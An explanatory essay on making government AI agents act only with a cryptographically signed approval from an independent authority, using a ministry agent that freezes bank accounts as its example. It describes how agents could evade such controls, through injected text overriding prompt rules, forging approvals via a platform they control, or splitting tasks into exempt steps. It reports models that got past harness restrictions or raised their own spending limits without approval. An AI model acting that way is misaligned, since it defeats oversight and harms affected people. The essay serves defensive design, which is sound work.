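# Making government AI systems act only with a cryptographic approval from an independent authority

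## What it means to bind a government AI system to an outside approval

Many legal systems require officials to get permission from someone outside their own chain of command before they tap a phone or search a house. Engineers could build the same requirement into the software of a government AI system. A law would list certain high-stakes actions, and the system could take them only while it held a digital approval cryptographically signed by a judge or commissioner who does not work for the agency that runs it. Without a valid signature, the software would block the action even if the head of the agency had ordered it.

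In this design, the operator is the government agency that runs the AI system and wants the task done. A designated task is a kind of action that the law lists as needing approval. The approving body is the judge, commissioner or panel whose signature the law requires. A signed approval is a message that states exactly what may be done, by which system and until when. The gate is the component that checks the signed approval and either lets the task run or refuses it.

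### An agent that can freeze bank accounts

A language model on its own produces only text. It becomes an AI agent when developers connect it to other software and let it issue commands, called tool calls. A tool call is a short structured message that names a function and gives its input values, for instance "freeze account" with an account number and an end date. Another program carries out the command and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) lists paying, filing and modifying records among the things agents now do this way, often through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

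Ordinary application code sets most of the limits on such agents. A developer decides which tools to expose and may add a confirmation box to a few. Racioppi objects that nobody can inspect, sign or revoke these permissions separately from the program around them, and that the same code both decides and executes, so a bug or a manipulated agent can get past the limits. Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, makes the narrower objection that existing access systems establish who an agent is and what authority it has received, but do not in themselves produce evidence that a specific request satisfies the policy.

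Suppose a country's interior ministry runs an AI agent that reads reports of suspicious transactions, picks out accounts with apparent links to organised crime, and can freeze an account by sending a command to the bank. Parliament has passed a law requiring a judicial commissioner, a senior judge outside the ministry, to sign for each freeze. The ministry is the operator, the commissioner is the approving body, and the freeze is the designated task. The command takes effect at once, so the account holder's rent payment fails that afternoon.

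Governments have already harmed people with automation much cruder than AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by automatically averaging their income, a method that a Royal Commission found unlawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes that governments register AI agents and record the legal authority for each act, cites research that traces the failure to a missing layer between the policy and its execution. The scheme had no channel for escalating doubtful cases and no published criteria for testing a decision. Requiring an independent authority to sign each debt would have given an outsider many chances to examine the averaging method, though the outsider might not have objected.

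### The double lock, and why it is not a lock

The legal model for the commissioner in the example is British. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister decides to issue a warrant to intercept someone's communications, and a Judicial Commissioner then reviews that decision. The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects the agencies that use these powers. According to IPCO's *Authorisations*, no warrant for the most intrusive powers can be issued without a commissioner's approval, except in urgent cases. This two-stage approval, known as the double lock, covered all warrants for investigatory powers by December 2018, as IPCO's *Safeguards governing investigatory powers now in effect* (2018) announced.

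Under section 23 of the Act, the commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions about whether an interception warrant is necessary on one of the grounds in the Act and whether the conduct it would authorise is proportionate to its aim. The commissioner applies the same standard as a court in judicial review, the procedure by which British courts test whether an official decision was lawful. Roughly, this means the commissioner examines the minister's reasoning rather than deciding afresh, although the Act also demands enough care to meet its privacy duties. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister may then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to decide.

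IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) notes that commissioners refused few applications in 2023, as in earlier years. It counts just under 360,000 authorisations across all powers that year, many of them routine requests for communications data that never reach a judge. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) shows that, in one sensitive category, commissioners approved 141 of 144 applications to keep material covered by lawyer-client privilege. Figures like these are equally consistent with careful applicants and lenient judges.

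The double lock is a rule about when officials may act. It works because officials obey it and because courts and inspectors can respond when they do not. If parliament only applies the same rule to the ministry's agent, an official can still tell the agent to freeze an account without the commissioner's approval, and the account will freeze the same day. The freeze is unlawful, so the account holder can sue, and an inspector may discover it later. With a technical lock, the agent can still compose the command, but the gate blocks it because it has no signed approval, so it never reaches the bank.

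*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a small working proof of concept for that second arrangement. An agent usually holds the passwords and executes actions itself, but here it has no power to execute the actions on a list. It declares what it intends to do, collects signed statements from independent sources that the conditions hold, and passes them to a hub, which checks the signatures against keys it already knows and refuses by default. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, the agent needs signed statements from the patient-record system, a drug-interaction service and the licensing authority. The agent cannot fabricate these statements because it does not have the signing keys.

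### Hashes, keys and signatures

A digital signature depends on two pieces of mathematics, and the cryptographic hash is the simpler one. A hash function computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single digit of an account number in a freeze order gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash serves as a fingerprint for the file. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) suggests that developers could hash a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) right after training, store the hash in several safe places, and use it later to check whether anyone has tampered with the model.

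The other piece is the key pair, which consists of two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Anyone with the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. With a well-chosen scheme and key size, it is infeasible to work out the private key from the public one.

A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how signing and checking work. Suppose the commissioner's public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the hash of the freeze order is 4. To sign, the commissioner's device raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the gate raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and again divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash of the order, so the signature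 is valid. If the ministry had altered the order after the commissioner signed it, the hash would have been different and the check would have failed.

Anyone can break the toy example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11, and the private key follows from those factors. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and real systems also format the hash in a prescribed way before signing it. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub uses a different scheme, Ed25519, which uses different mathematics, but the gate still runs the same yes-or-no test. A signed freeze order is as readable as an unsigned one unless somebody also encrypts it.

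A valid signature shows only that someone with access to the commissioner's private key signed this exact order. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) explains that signatures authenticate origin by certifying that the sender of a message knew a certain key. Someone who stole the key could produce an equally valid signature, and so could a commissioner who signed without reading. The check also does not establish whether the evidence in the file was true. Salfeld-Nebgen makes the same point about the hub, which can verify that a source signed a statement but not that the statement is true. Racioppi writes that such constraints "bound authority, not judgment".

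Some researchers want to narrow this gap. *Cryptographic certificates of validity* proposes that an agent attach a short mathematical proof that its action meets stated constraints, and a related scheme by Fernández-Fernández links the agent, the request, the circumstances and the policy. For the ministry's agent, such a proof could show that an account's balance is under a legal ceiling, but not that the suspicion against the account holder was reasonable, because nobody has expressed reasonableness as a formula.

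A series of valid signatures also does not show that the actions are lawful as a whole. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the model does not stop an agent that breaks a harmful goal into individually legitimate steps. For example, forty freezes, each supported by a plausible file, might together cover the main donors of one opposition party. Commissioners who review the files one at a time, or divide them among themselves, could sign all forty in good faith.

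### Four parties who might defeat the arrangement

The design has to be secure against an outside attacker, the AI system, the operator and the approving body, and their capabilities differ widely.

An outside attacker, such as a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service, might want to freeze a rival's accounts or change the account number in a genuine order. Signatures protect well against both as long as the private key stays secret, so the attacker's best option is to steal the key or break into the gate.

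The AI system runs inside the ministry's network and drafts the requests. It might send a freeze command without approval by mistake, because someone has planted instructions in a document it reads, or because it is pursuing an aim its developers never intended. If the gate is sound, the command won't reach the bank in any of these cases. The files are harder to protect, because an agent that writes the summary the commissioner relies on can get a valid signature for a bad freeze by leaving out evidence against it.

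The operator is the most difficult of the four because the ministry owns the computers, employs the engineers and can order them to remove the gate. Most technical work on approvals for agents gives the operator less attention than a judge would. Racioppi's system, for example, has measures against a manipulated agent, a malicious tool, an operator who tampers with the record and a principal who later denies having given permission. But the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, also signs the permissions. The interior ministry's law requires a signature that the ministry cannot produce. If the ministry were the principal in Racioppi's system, it would sign its own permissions, and the signature would prove to an auditor only that the ministry had wanted the freeze.

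The commissioner who approves requests can sign all of them, give way to political pressure or lose the key. A commissioner can also refuse every request, which amounts to a veto over lawful police work if no one else can approve them. A ministry may collude with a compliant commissioner, and together they can satisfy every cryptographic check.

### The argument for a technical lock

The case for backing a legal duty with a technical mechanism starts with the people AI systems would replace. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through a society. AI systems that could do those jobs and were built to obey one leader would end that dependence. Forethought's more recent article, *Policy ideas to ensure responsible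 government deployment of AI*, cites South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when several military commanders refused orders, and says this probably averted something worse. It adds that the friction of a large bureaucracy has also restrained governments.

O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that American soldiers and civil servants have strong reasons to resist an abuse, because they have their own obligation to obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections. An AI system built to obey does not fear prosecution or disgrace. In the invented ministry, any of the two hundred clerks who freeze accounts by hand might refuse to act on a list of opposition donors, or leak it. The agent does the work of all of them. Requiring the commissioner's signature puts a human being, whom the ministry does not appoint, back into the process.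 One commissioner is a weak substitute for two hundred clerks who might object, but the commissioner can stop the freeze, which most clerks never could.

Other ways to restore the check look weaker. The company that supplies the AI could forbid certain uses by contract. Forethought considered this approach particularly promising in 2025 but was more doubtful in a later article. Companies are badly placed to police government use, partly because government contracts often require that the supplier retain no data, and Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon suggests that insisting on limits can harm a supplier. Developers could also train the system to refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe, who has argued for such "law-following" AI, accepts that the law will always have gaps and that clever systems will be good at finding them. A gate avoids that difficulty because it checks a signature against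 a key and leaves the commissioner to interpret the law.

Forethought's own proposals concern weapons. Its 2025 report recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders to military systems would either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking officials, "with possible judicial vetoes". The later article's ideas for autonomous weapons include multi-party authorization, limits on where the weapons can operate, and a cap on the autonomous force any one human can command. The article calls the issue urgent because in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs these weapons, and the department could rescind it at any time. Neither text specifies a signature scheme.

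Applying the idea to bank accounts therefore extends it beyond weapons, and the argument is somewhat weaker there because a bank can unfreeze an account. A ministry will also want far more freezes than an army wants strikes, so each signature causes more delay relative to what it protects. Still, automation makes it easy to repeat an error or abuse across thousands of accounts before anyone reviews it, and that harm is serious.

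### Whether the law is enough

The opposing view is that legislatures, courts and penalties already do this job and should continue to do so. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, comes close to this view in a commentary on military and surveillance uses of AI. It wants Congress to set clear limits on how agencies use government data, stop them buying from data brokers what they could not otherwise obtain, and require approval processes such as subpoenas and warrants, in line with existing constitutional doctrine. All the remedies in the commentary are legal ones, though it does not discuss technical locks and so does not reject them. O'Keefe, who proposes that Congress approve major deployments in advance, would also enforce the rule through civil and criminal penalties for officials who wilfully break it and suppliers who wilfully help them.

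British experience supports this view. IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities, which ask for approval because the law requires it. In its report for 2024, IPCO found a "generally strong culture of compliance" and said that authorities had a healthy habit of reporting their own errors. If they mostly obey without a lock, then adding one brings expense, delay and new ways for things to break, and protects against something that seldom happens. A sceptic could add that the lock exists only because a statute requires it, so a government prepared to defy statutes will sooner or later defy that one.

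The good record belongs to human officials, in offices where a colleague might object, and is little evidence of what would happen in an office where software does the work. The record also has gaps that closed only because the overseer persisted. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the Investigatory Powers Commissioner access to certain documents, the first refusal of its kind by a public authority. The government released them in September 2024, after the commissioner challenged the decision. Martin (2026), in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*, reports that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has lost track of thousands of memory sticks, drives and discs, some of which may hold data obtained under the Investigatory Powers Act. The commissioner said that the underlying issues had first come up several years earlier. Neither case involved a warrant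 that bypassed the double lock, but both show how long an overseer can wait for facts controlled by the agency it oversees. An AI agent can freeze a great many accounts in that time. O'Keefe relies on penalties but still concludes that the speed and scale of AI make approval beforehand at least as important as review afterwards.

The sceptic's last point, that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, is harder to answer, and Forethought largely grants it. It hopes that safeguards become harder to remove as they become established and well justified. The ministry's case gives this modest hope some support. One official can ignore a legal duty with one instruction, but removing a working lock takes engineers, time and probably some explanation to the commissioner, who has stopped receiving requests. The lock still needs the law behind it, since only a statute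 can define which tasks are covered and make tampering a crime. In a country where officials obey the law anyway, the lock will mostly catch mistakes. It is more valuable when the operator has automated the work and means to break the rule, but its value then depends almost entirely on how hard it is for the operator to remove.

### What governments have built so far

No government is publicly known to have built or ordered the whole arrangement. Confidence in this is moderate, because procurement records are scattered and a classified system would leave little public trace. Britain, which has the closest legal model, oversees AI in this field by inspection. In 2024 IPCO defined which AI tools fall within its remit, including tools that help prepare warrant applications and tools that analyse the data obtained. Its inspectors now use that definition on their visits.

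The technical side has prototypes. Salfeld-Nebgen's hub is public code with worked examples from software and medicine. Racioppi's system is still being built and has performance targets but no results. One target is that the check should add no more than 5 per cent to a tool's typical running time in at least 95 per cent of automatic decisions. Racioppi maps the design onto the European Union's AI Act, which requires that humans be able to oversee and interrupt high-risk systems. The design allows all the overseers to be the operator's own staff.

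## Where the system checks for a valid approval

The gate is a program, so whoever runs the computer it is on can usually change it. In the bank-freeze example, engineers could put the gate inside the AI model, in the ministry's software around the model, at the bank, or on the chips that run the model. The ministry can remove a gate it runs itself with a software update, but it needs the bank's help to remove one at the bank.

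### The reference monitor

Security engineers have had a standard for components that check permissions since the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. The risk was that a user with a legitimate account might write a program that took control of the operating system and read everyone's files. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user running it may do.

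Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism: nobody can tamper with it, every action passes through it, and it is small enough to analyse and test completely. Without complete testing, he argued, nobody can know that the check works in all cases. He added that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. That includes even a forgotten maintenance tool at the ministry, if it can freeze accounts without going through the gate.

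A Honeywell system of the period failed all three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check stopped whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times. A gate for signed approvals only has to compare a few fields and verify a signature, so engineers have a realistic chance of keeping it small.

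### Four places for the gate

Putting the rule in the model is the cheapest option. A developer can train the model to refuse a freeze unless it has a valid approval, or the ministry can write the rule into the instructions the model receives with each task. But the developer can later remove the rule by retraining the model, and the ministry can remove it from the instructions in minutes. If the model makes a mistake, nothing else stops the freeze, because the same component makes the decision and enforces the rule.

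*Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats AI agents as a kind of operating system, argues that a reference monitor cannot sit in the prompt. The rule would reach the model in the same input as the untrusted documents it should control, and text in those documents can override it, however carefully developers word the rule or train the model. A second model that watches the first has a similar weakness, since it also reads text that the agent controls. A model also fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely, because nobody can do that with billions of weights. Training is still useful, because a model that rarely attempts an improper freeze leaves fewer for the gate to block.

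The software around the model, which developers call a harness, receives each tool call and passes it on. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a gate in this position. The gate runs in a separate process from the model and applies a series of checks to every tool call, any of which can block the call. The design meets Anderson's requirements only if the model has no other route to its tools. The monitor in *Kairos* (2026) is instead placed where the host computer sends and receives all its data, because a check on tool calls covers only the actions that an agent declares.

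A sound harness blocks the freeze even if the model errs. But the ministry's engineers install and update the harness, so the ministry can change the approval check whenever it likes. A capable agent may also be able to interfere with software on its own machine. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview repeatedly got past restrictions in their harness, as Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) note in *I-HITL*, a study of human approval for AI agents.

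A gate at the bank is much harder for the ministry to change. The bank keeps a copy of the commissioner's public key and refuses any freeze command that lacks a valid signature, whether the command came from a mistaken model or an official's order. The government could press the bank to remove the gate, but the bank would have to cooperate, and some of its staff would know.

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) cites a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 for spying on a love interest and forging judges' signatures to continue the eavesdropping for about a year. An outside company that checked digital signatures would have rejected the forgeries, unless the prosecutor had also obtained a judge's key. But Frankle and colleagues do not assume that companies are trustworthy. In their threat model, a company may collude with investigators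 and hand over data without any order, while appearing to comply.

Every bank would have to modify its systems, which is a real expense. Some designated tasks also involve no outside service. If the agent searches the ministry's own database of travel records, the ministry owns both the agent and the database, so the approving body or another agency would have to run the database's gate on separate machines.

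A chip could be designed to run the model only with a signed licence. The manufacturer, or whoever controls the chip's internal software, could change this gate more easily than the ministry could, even though the chip is in the ministry's building. The arithmetic a chip does for a freeze also looks much like the arithmetic it does for a letter to a taxpayer, so if the model errs, the chip will run the mistaken calculation like any other. Chips are more useful in a supporting role, because some can sign a statement about which gate software they are running.

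The bank is therefore the best place to check for a valid approval of a freeze. A second check in the harness would be easy to add and would catch most mistakes before they left the ministry.

### Why the gate must hold the credentials

A check achieves little if the agent can act without it. Suppose the ministry's agent has a password that lets it freeze accounts, and it is instructed to consult the gate first. If it skips this step, it can send the freeze order straight to the bank, and the bank will accept it.

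The remedy is to keep the password away from the agent, as Salfeld-Nebgen's hub does. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues in its conclusion that an agent cannot misuse a credential that the organisation never issued to its system, however well the agent reasons or evades controls. This protection should therefore last as models improve. Filters that try to recognise bad behaviour lack this advantage, since a more capable agent may be better at hiding it.

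The gate should hold the credential instead and use it only after its checks succeed. If the bank runs the gate, this happens almost automatically, because the ministry's login only shows the bank who is asking, and only the gate can change an account's status. If the ministry runs the gate, its administrators can reach the credential, and there may be old copies on clerks' terminals, in backups and on test systems. The ministry would have to find and cancel every copy, because an agent with broad access to the network may come across one.

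### A freeze from request to execution or refusal

Suppose the bank runs the gate and the agent proposes to freeze account 4471 for 30 days.

1. The agent finds a suspicious pattern of transfers and drafts a request. It has no credential that can freeze anything.
2. The ministry sends the request and the evidence to the commissioner. The commissioner either refuses, which ends the matter, or signs an approval for this account and this period.
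3. The agent sends the freeze command to the bank and attaches the signed approval.
4. The gate holds the command and works out what it would do to the account. If the effect is a designated task and there is no approval, the gate refuses.
5. The gate checks the signature with the commissioner's public key, which the bank obtained beforehand. It never accepts a key that arrives with the request.
6. The gate checks that the approval is still in date, names the ministry's system and has not already served for an earlier freeze.
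7. The gate compares the approval with the command. If the commissioner signed for account 4471 and the command names account 4417, the gate refuses.
8. If every check succeeds, the gate records the approval as spent and freezes the account. If any check fails, the account stays open and the gate returns a reason to the ministry.

Existing designs cover the middle of this sequence. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) specifies a signed record of human authorisation that travels with a task from agent to agent. Each recipient carries out seven checks in a fixed order and rejects the record if any fails. The recipient needs only the issuer's public key, an identifier for the current session and the time, so a bank could run similar checks at three in the morning without contacting the commissioner's office. But the protocol leaves enforcement to other software and, unlike the gate in step 7, does not compare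 the action with what the human authorised.

Even with that comparison, a system can check one instruction and then carry out another. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish the link between an approval and a request from the link between the request and what the computer finally does, and call this separation a central open problem. The bank can reduce this risk by having the gate build the freeze instruction from the text the commissioner signed and discard the agent's version.

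In step 8, the bank's computer might crash after the gate has recorded the approval as spent but before it has frozen the account. In a similar case, *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing rules for agents, deducts an attempt from the agent's quota once the monitor has admitted it, even if nobody knows whether the attempt worked. Under the same rule, the ministry would have to go back to the commissioner for another approval. Freezing the account before recording the approval as spent would avoid that delay, but a crash between the two could let the ministry use one approval twice.

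The gate has to do all this before the freeze takes effect. *Kairos* distinguishes changes to stored data, which a computer can prepare and then abandon, from effects on outside parties, which are irreversible once the system sends them. For example, if a rent payment fails while an account is frozen, the bank can't undo that failure by reversing the entry that marks the account as frozen.

### The 2014 warrant protocol

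Cryptographers had already designed a system in which one party authorises another to get data from a third. In 2014, Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten, Dan Boneh and colleagues at Princeton and Stanford released a protocol for access to data under a warrant. The White House was then planning to leave Americans' call records with the phone companies and to require the National Security Agency to get a warrant before reading them. Felten explains how the protocol works in *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

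The data source, such as a phone company, holds the records. The court decides whether the investigator, such as the agency, may read one of them. When the court issues an order, it also publishes a sealed version, which hides which record the order covers but commits the court to that record. The investigator can read the record only if the court has issued a valid order for it and published the sealed version.

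The court learns which record the investigator wants, and the investigator learns the contents of only that record. Outsiders see only that a sealed order exists. If someone later challenges the order, the court can unseal it to show everyone which record it covered. The data source need not learn at the time which record the investigator has read. The system also keeps a log of all surveillance actions and encrypts much of it with a secret escrow key, according to Frankle and colleagues. Felten reports that one of the more advanced versions ran reasonably fast on national-scale data sets.

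The protocol ensures that a court cannot later deny what it ordered, but it does not prevent the court from issuing an unjustified order or guarantee that the court is independent. Felten suggests that a senior FBI official could play the part of the "court" when the bureau issues a national security letter, a demand for records that needs no judge. The mathematics would work equally well, but the bureau would be authorising itself.

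Only part of this applies to the ministry's agent. Cryptography can keep a record unreadable until a court allows access, but it cannot by itself stop a bank from freezing an account, so the bank needs a gate that blocks any freeze without a valid approval. The bank must also learn which account to freeze. This is an advantage over the warrant protocol because the bank can then object that an order is too broad, which a phone company cannot do if it does not know which record the order covers. Under American practice, as Frankle and colleagues describe it, a company can contest a court order, and the judge may narrow or withdraw it. The bank may seldom contest one, since companies usually find it cheaper to cooperate.

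### When the agent controls the screen

In step 2 of the example, the commissioner reads a request and signs it. If the commissioner does this through a web page on the ministry's network, the agent may control what the page shows and what it sends back. Breckenridge and colleagues asked whether any protocol could make human approval reliable under those conditions.

Their model has a human, a platform that the agent fully controls, and a service that performs the action. The human can reach the service only through the platform. They require a protocol to be complete, meaning that the service accepts an approval that an honest human has given, and approval-binding, meaning that nobody can make the service accept an approval that the human did not give.

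They proved that no protocol can have both properties in this arrangement. The agent sees every message that reaches the commissioner and can send any message that the commissioner could send. It can therefore work out what the commissioner would send to approve a request, and send that to the bank even as the commissioner clicks "refuse". The bank cannot detect this because it receives the same messages as it would after a real approval. A password does not help if the commissioner set it up through the same platform, because the agent will have seen it.

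Approval therefore requires a trusted entity outside the agent's reach, such as a separate signing device. Breckenridge and colleagues then proved exactly which connections this entity needs. A confidential channel is one that the agent cannot read, and an authentic channel is one on which the agent cannot forge or alter messages. A secure protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

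- The device has a confidential channel to the human, or the human has an authentic channel to the device.
- The service has a confidential channel to the device, or the device has an authentic channel to the service.

Many ordinary devices fail the second condition. The bank has to know that the public key it registers belongs to the commissioner's device. Otherwise the agent can generate its own key pair and present that public key as the commissioner's. The device must therefore attest to its key by giving the bank evidence, traceable to the manufacturer, that the key was created inside the device. One-time codes sent by text message or email and common authenticator apps do not satisfy the conditions. Since the theorem concerns channels, a commissioner's office could presumably also meet the second condition by delivering its public key to the bank in person.

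Breckenridge and colleagues also define a stronger guarantee, which holds even when the human tries to hand approval to an agent. A commissioner with a backlog of files might want to do this. Preventing it requires a key that its owner cannot copy out of the device.

In tests with no attacker present, nine of ten leading models raised their own spending limit on a commercial payment wallet at least once in their 20 runs, without the human approval that the wallet was supposed to require. The researchers built a phone app that meets the stronger standard, assuming the phone's operating system is intact. The core of the accompanying service is about 800 lines of code, small enough that the complete analysis Anderson wanted is plausible.

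The proof applies to whoever controls the platform, so it covers a dishonest ministry as well as a misbehaving agent. But the model assumes that the service is honest and does exactly what the human approved. A database run by the ministry might not satisfy that assumption, though a bank might. The model also assumes that agents cannot physically operate devices, and it does not specify how the service identifies which human is holding the device. The proofs treat signatures as unforgeable and secrets as unguessable, and do not calculate any probabilities.

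Breckenridge and colleagues do not model whether the human understands the request or just presses the button, which actions should need approval, or what happens when harmless messages add up to a harmful result. They also name as open problems the infrastructure that runs AI models and the internal systems of large organisations, which include government ministries.

### Recognising a designated task

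A gate that checks signatures perfectly also needs a rule for which commands require one. A command named "freeze account" is easy to recognise, but banks usually have other ways to stop a customer from spending money, such as setting a daily payment limit of zero or placing an indefinite hold while they review the customer's identity. If the law lists only the freeze command, the agent might use one of the others, perhaps simply because it works and not to evade the law. The law should therefore define the designated task by its effect, for instance as any step that prevents customers from using the money in their accounts.

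The gate then has to work out an action's effects itself. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a monitor treat an agent's explanation of an action as an untrusted claim and check it against the application's own data. A bank is well placed to do this because it knows the account's current limit and balance. It can calculate that the new limit would leave the customer with nothing to spend, even if the agent has described the change as routine maintenance. A gate inside the ministry would have less information.

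Somebody also has to translate the statute into rules that a program can apply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) ranks a closely related job, turning plain-language goals into enforceable limits, among the hardest problems in the field. An AI model could draft the rules, but if the ministry's own agent drafted them, it would be setting its own limits, and anyone who manipulated it could gain extra powers. Lawyers and bank engineers could instead write templates for the common cases. Templates are less flexible but easier to check. Mistakes at this stage are serious because the gate will apply the rules exactly as written. *Agenra* uses a checker whose functions come with mathematical proofs, but it still cannot enforce a missing rule.

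### Tasks in small pieces

Even a complete list can fail when the agent splits a task into smaller steps. Suppose the law exempts holds of less than 24 hours from needing a signature, so that officials can stop a suspicious payment overnight. The agent could place a 23-hour hold on the same account every day for 30 days. Each hold would be lawful, but the customer would lose the use of the account for 690 of the 720 hours.

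*Bounded Agents* (2026) classes this kind of problem as a failure of authorisation, not of the model's alignment, because the permissions allow the forbidden result. A better-behaved model would produce that result less often, but a ministry that wanted it could still instruct the agent to produce it. Checking each call more carefully does not help. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that every step can be on a list of permitted actions while the task as a whole grows beyond what anyone authorised.

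A gate that keeps a running total can catch repeated holds. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the basic cycle. The monitor pauses a command, calculates the state that would follow, and tests that state against the policy. It then either blocks the command and discards the calculated state, or runs the command and saves the new state. For the bank, the state could be *h*, the number of hours the account has been on hold in the past 30 days. If a new command would add *d* hours, the gate requires a signature whenever *h* + *d* is 24 or more. The first 23-hour hold passes without a signature, but the second would bring the total to 46 hours, so it needs the commissioner's signature.

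The gate counts only what the law specifies. If it kept only a total for each account, it would not detect a ministry putting 400 different accounts on hold for 23 hours each on the day before an election. A daily limit on the number of accounts put on hold would catch this, but only if someone can see the total across all banks. If the ministry spread the holds evenly over 20 banks, each bank would see only 20 holds. The banks could report every hold to the commissioner's office, which would keep the national total and tell them when the exemption had run out.

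Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested a more general monitor that tracks where information came from. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and asks to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the monitor can detect the violation only by tracing the report back to the invoices. The monitor can return "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and in these tests the gate blocked both violations and unknowns.

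The gate reduced the number of runs in which two small language models carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, out of 120 runs each with malicious instructions. It also slightly reduced the number of legitimate runs completed, from 104 to 100 out of 120 for one model and from 110 to 106 for the other. The full monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of the accumulated state. The two models are far weaker than the agents a ministry could use now, and a fixed strategy for evading the monitor already reduced its detections to 60 of 80. The results support keeping a history, but they give little indication of how a stronger agent would fare against the monitor.

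Instead of listing the actions that need a signature, the system can list those that don't and require one for everything else. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls this principle fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion. If the bank later adds a new way to restrict accounts, the gate will require a signature for it until parliament decides otherwise. If the gate required signatures only for listed tasks, the agent could use the new command without one until somebody noticed.

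Default refusal causes more problems in daily use. When Hossain and colleagues gave their monitor incomplete records, it blocked so many uncertain cases that the share of legitimate work completed fell from 83 to 77 per cent. A commissioner who receives hundreds of trivial requests will probably start signing without reading, and the ministry will ask parliament for broad exemptions. The system still needs running totals, because an agent can combine exempt actions.

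The best mix of signed and exempt commands depends on where the gate is. A bank might offer the ministry only a dozen commands, and parliament could require a signature for all but a few harmless ones, such as checking whether an account exists. Parliament could also limit the total use of any exempt command that might add up to a freeze if repeated. Inside the ministry, where the agent opens files, runs searches and drafts letters all day, the commissioner would get a request every few seconds under the same rule.

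## What the judge sees and signs

The gate at the bank can enforce only what the commissioner has signed, so the text of the approval matters as much as the signature. Judges already sign orders that private companies carry out, such as warrants to search email accounts. Courts write these orders for people to read, and the companies that receive them have no reliable way to check that they are genuine.

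### How an American warrant reaches a company

In *WarrInt*, Ukani, Greer and colleagues interviewed judges, clerks, agents, prosecutors and company staff to trace how a US federal search warrant is processed. A prosecutor fills in an application and a draft warrant, and adds an agent's sworn account of the evidence. One attachment gives the company's address, and another lists the accounts to search and the data the company must hand over. A magistrate judge questions the agent under oath, then rejects the request, changes it or signs it.

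After the judge signs, a court clerk adds a case number and often a stamp or seal. Some judges sign a printout in ink, which the clerk scans, and others put an image of their signature into a PDF. The agent then sends the warrant through a web portal or by email, fax or post, or delivers it by hand. Agents have successfully submitted screenshots of a warrant, with their open browser tabs visible, in place of the document.

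Forgeries succeed because the company that receives them has little to check them against. Courts seal most warrants, so a clerk may not confirm that one exists, and there is no central register of the country's 1.2 million or more sworn officers. Company staff typically spend a few minutes checking that each warrant is complete, signed and lawful on its face. Forgers usually copy and paste a judge's signature, according to *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2021). In September 2023, Verizon accepted a fake search warrant and gave a woman's address to her stalker.

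An ordinary digital signature would stop these forgeries, but genuine warrants would also fail verification. The signature covers the hash of the whole file, which changes when the clerk adds a case number or someone scans the warrant. A fax also can't carry a signature stored inside a PDF.

Ukani and colleagues built a prototype, WarrInt, that signs the words on the page instead of the file. When the clerk files the warrant, software reads each word and its position, signs that list with the judge's or court's private key, and prints the list and signature as a page of dense barcodes. The company's software checks the signature, reads the warrant again and highlights any differences from the signed list. An analyst then separates harmless differences, such as a smudge near the seal, from ones that matter, such as a changed email address.

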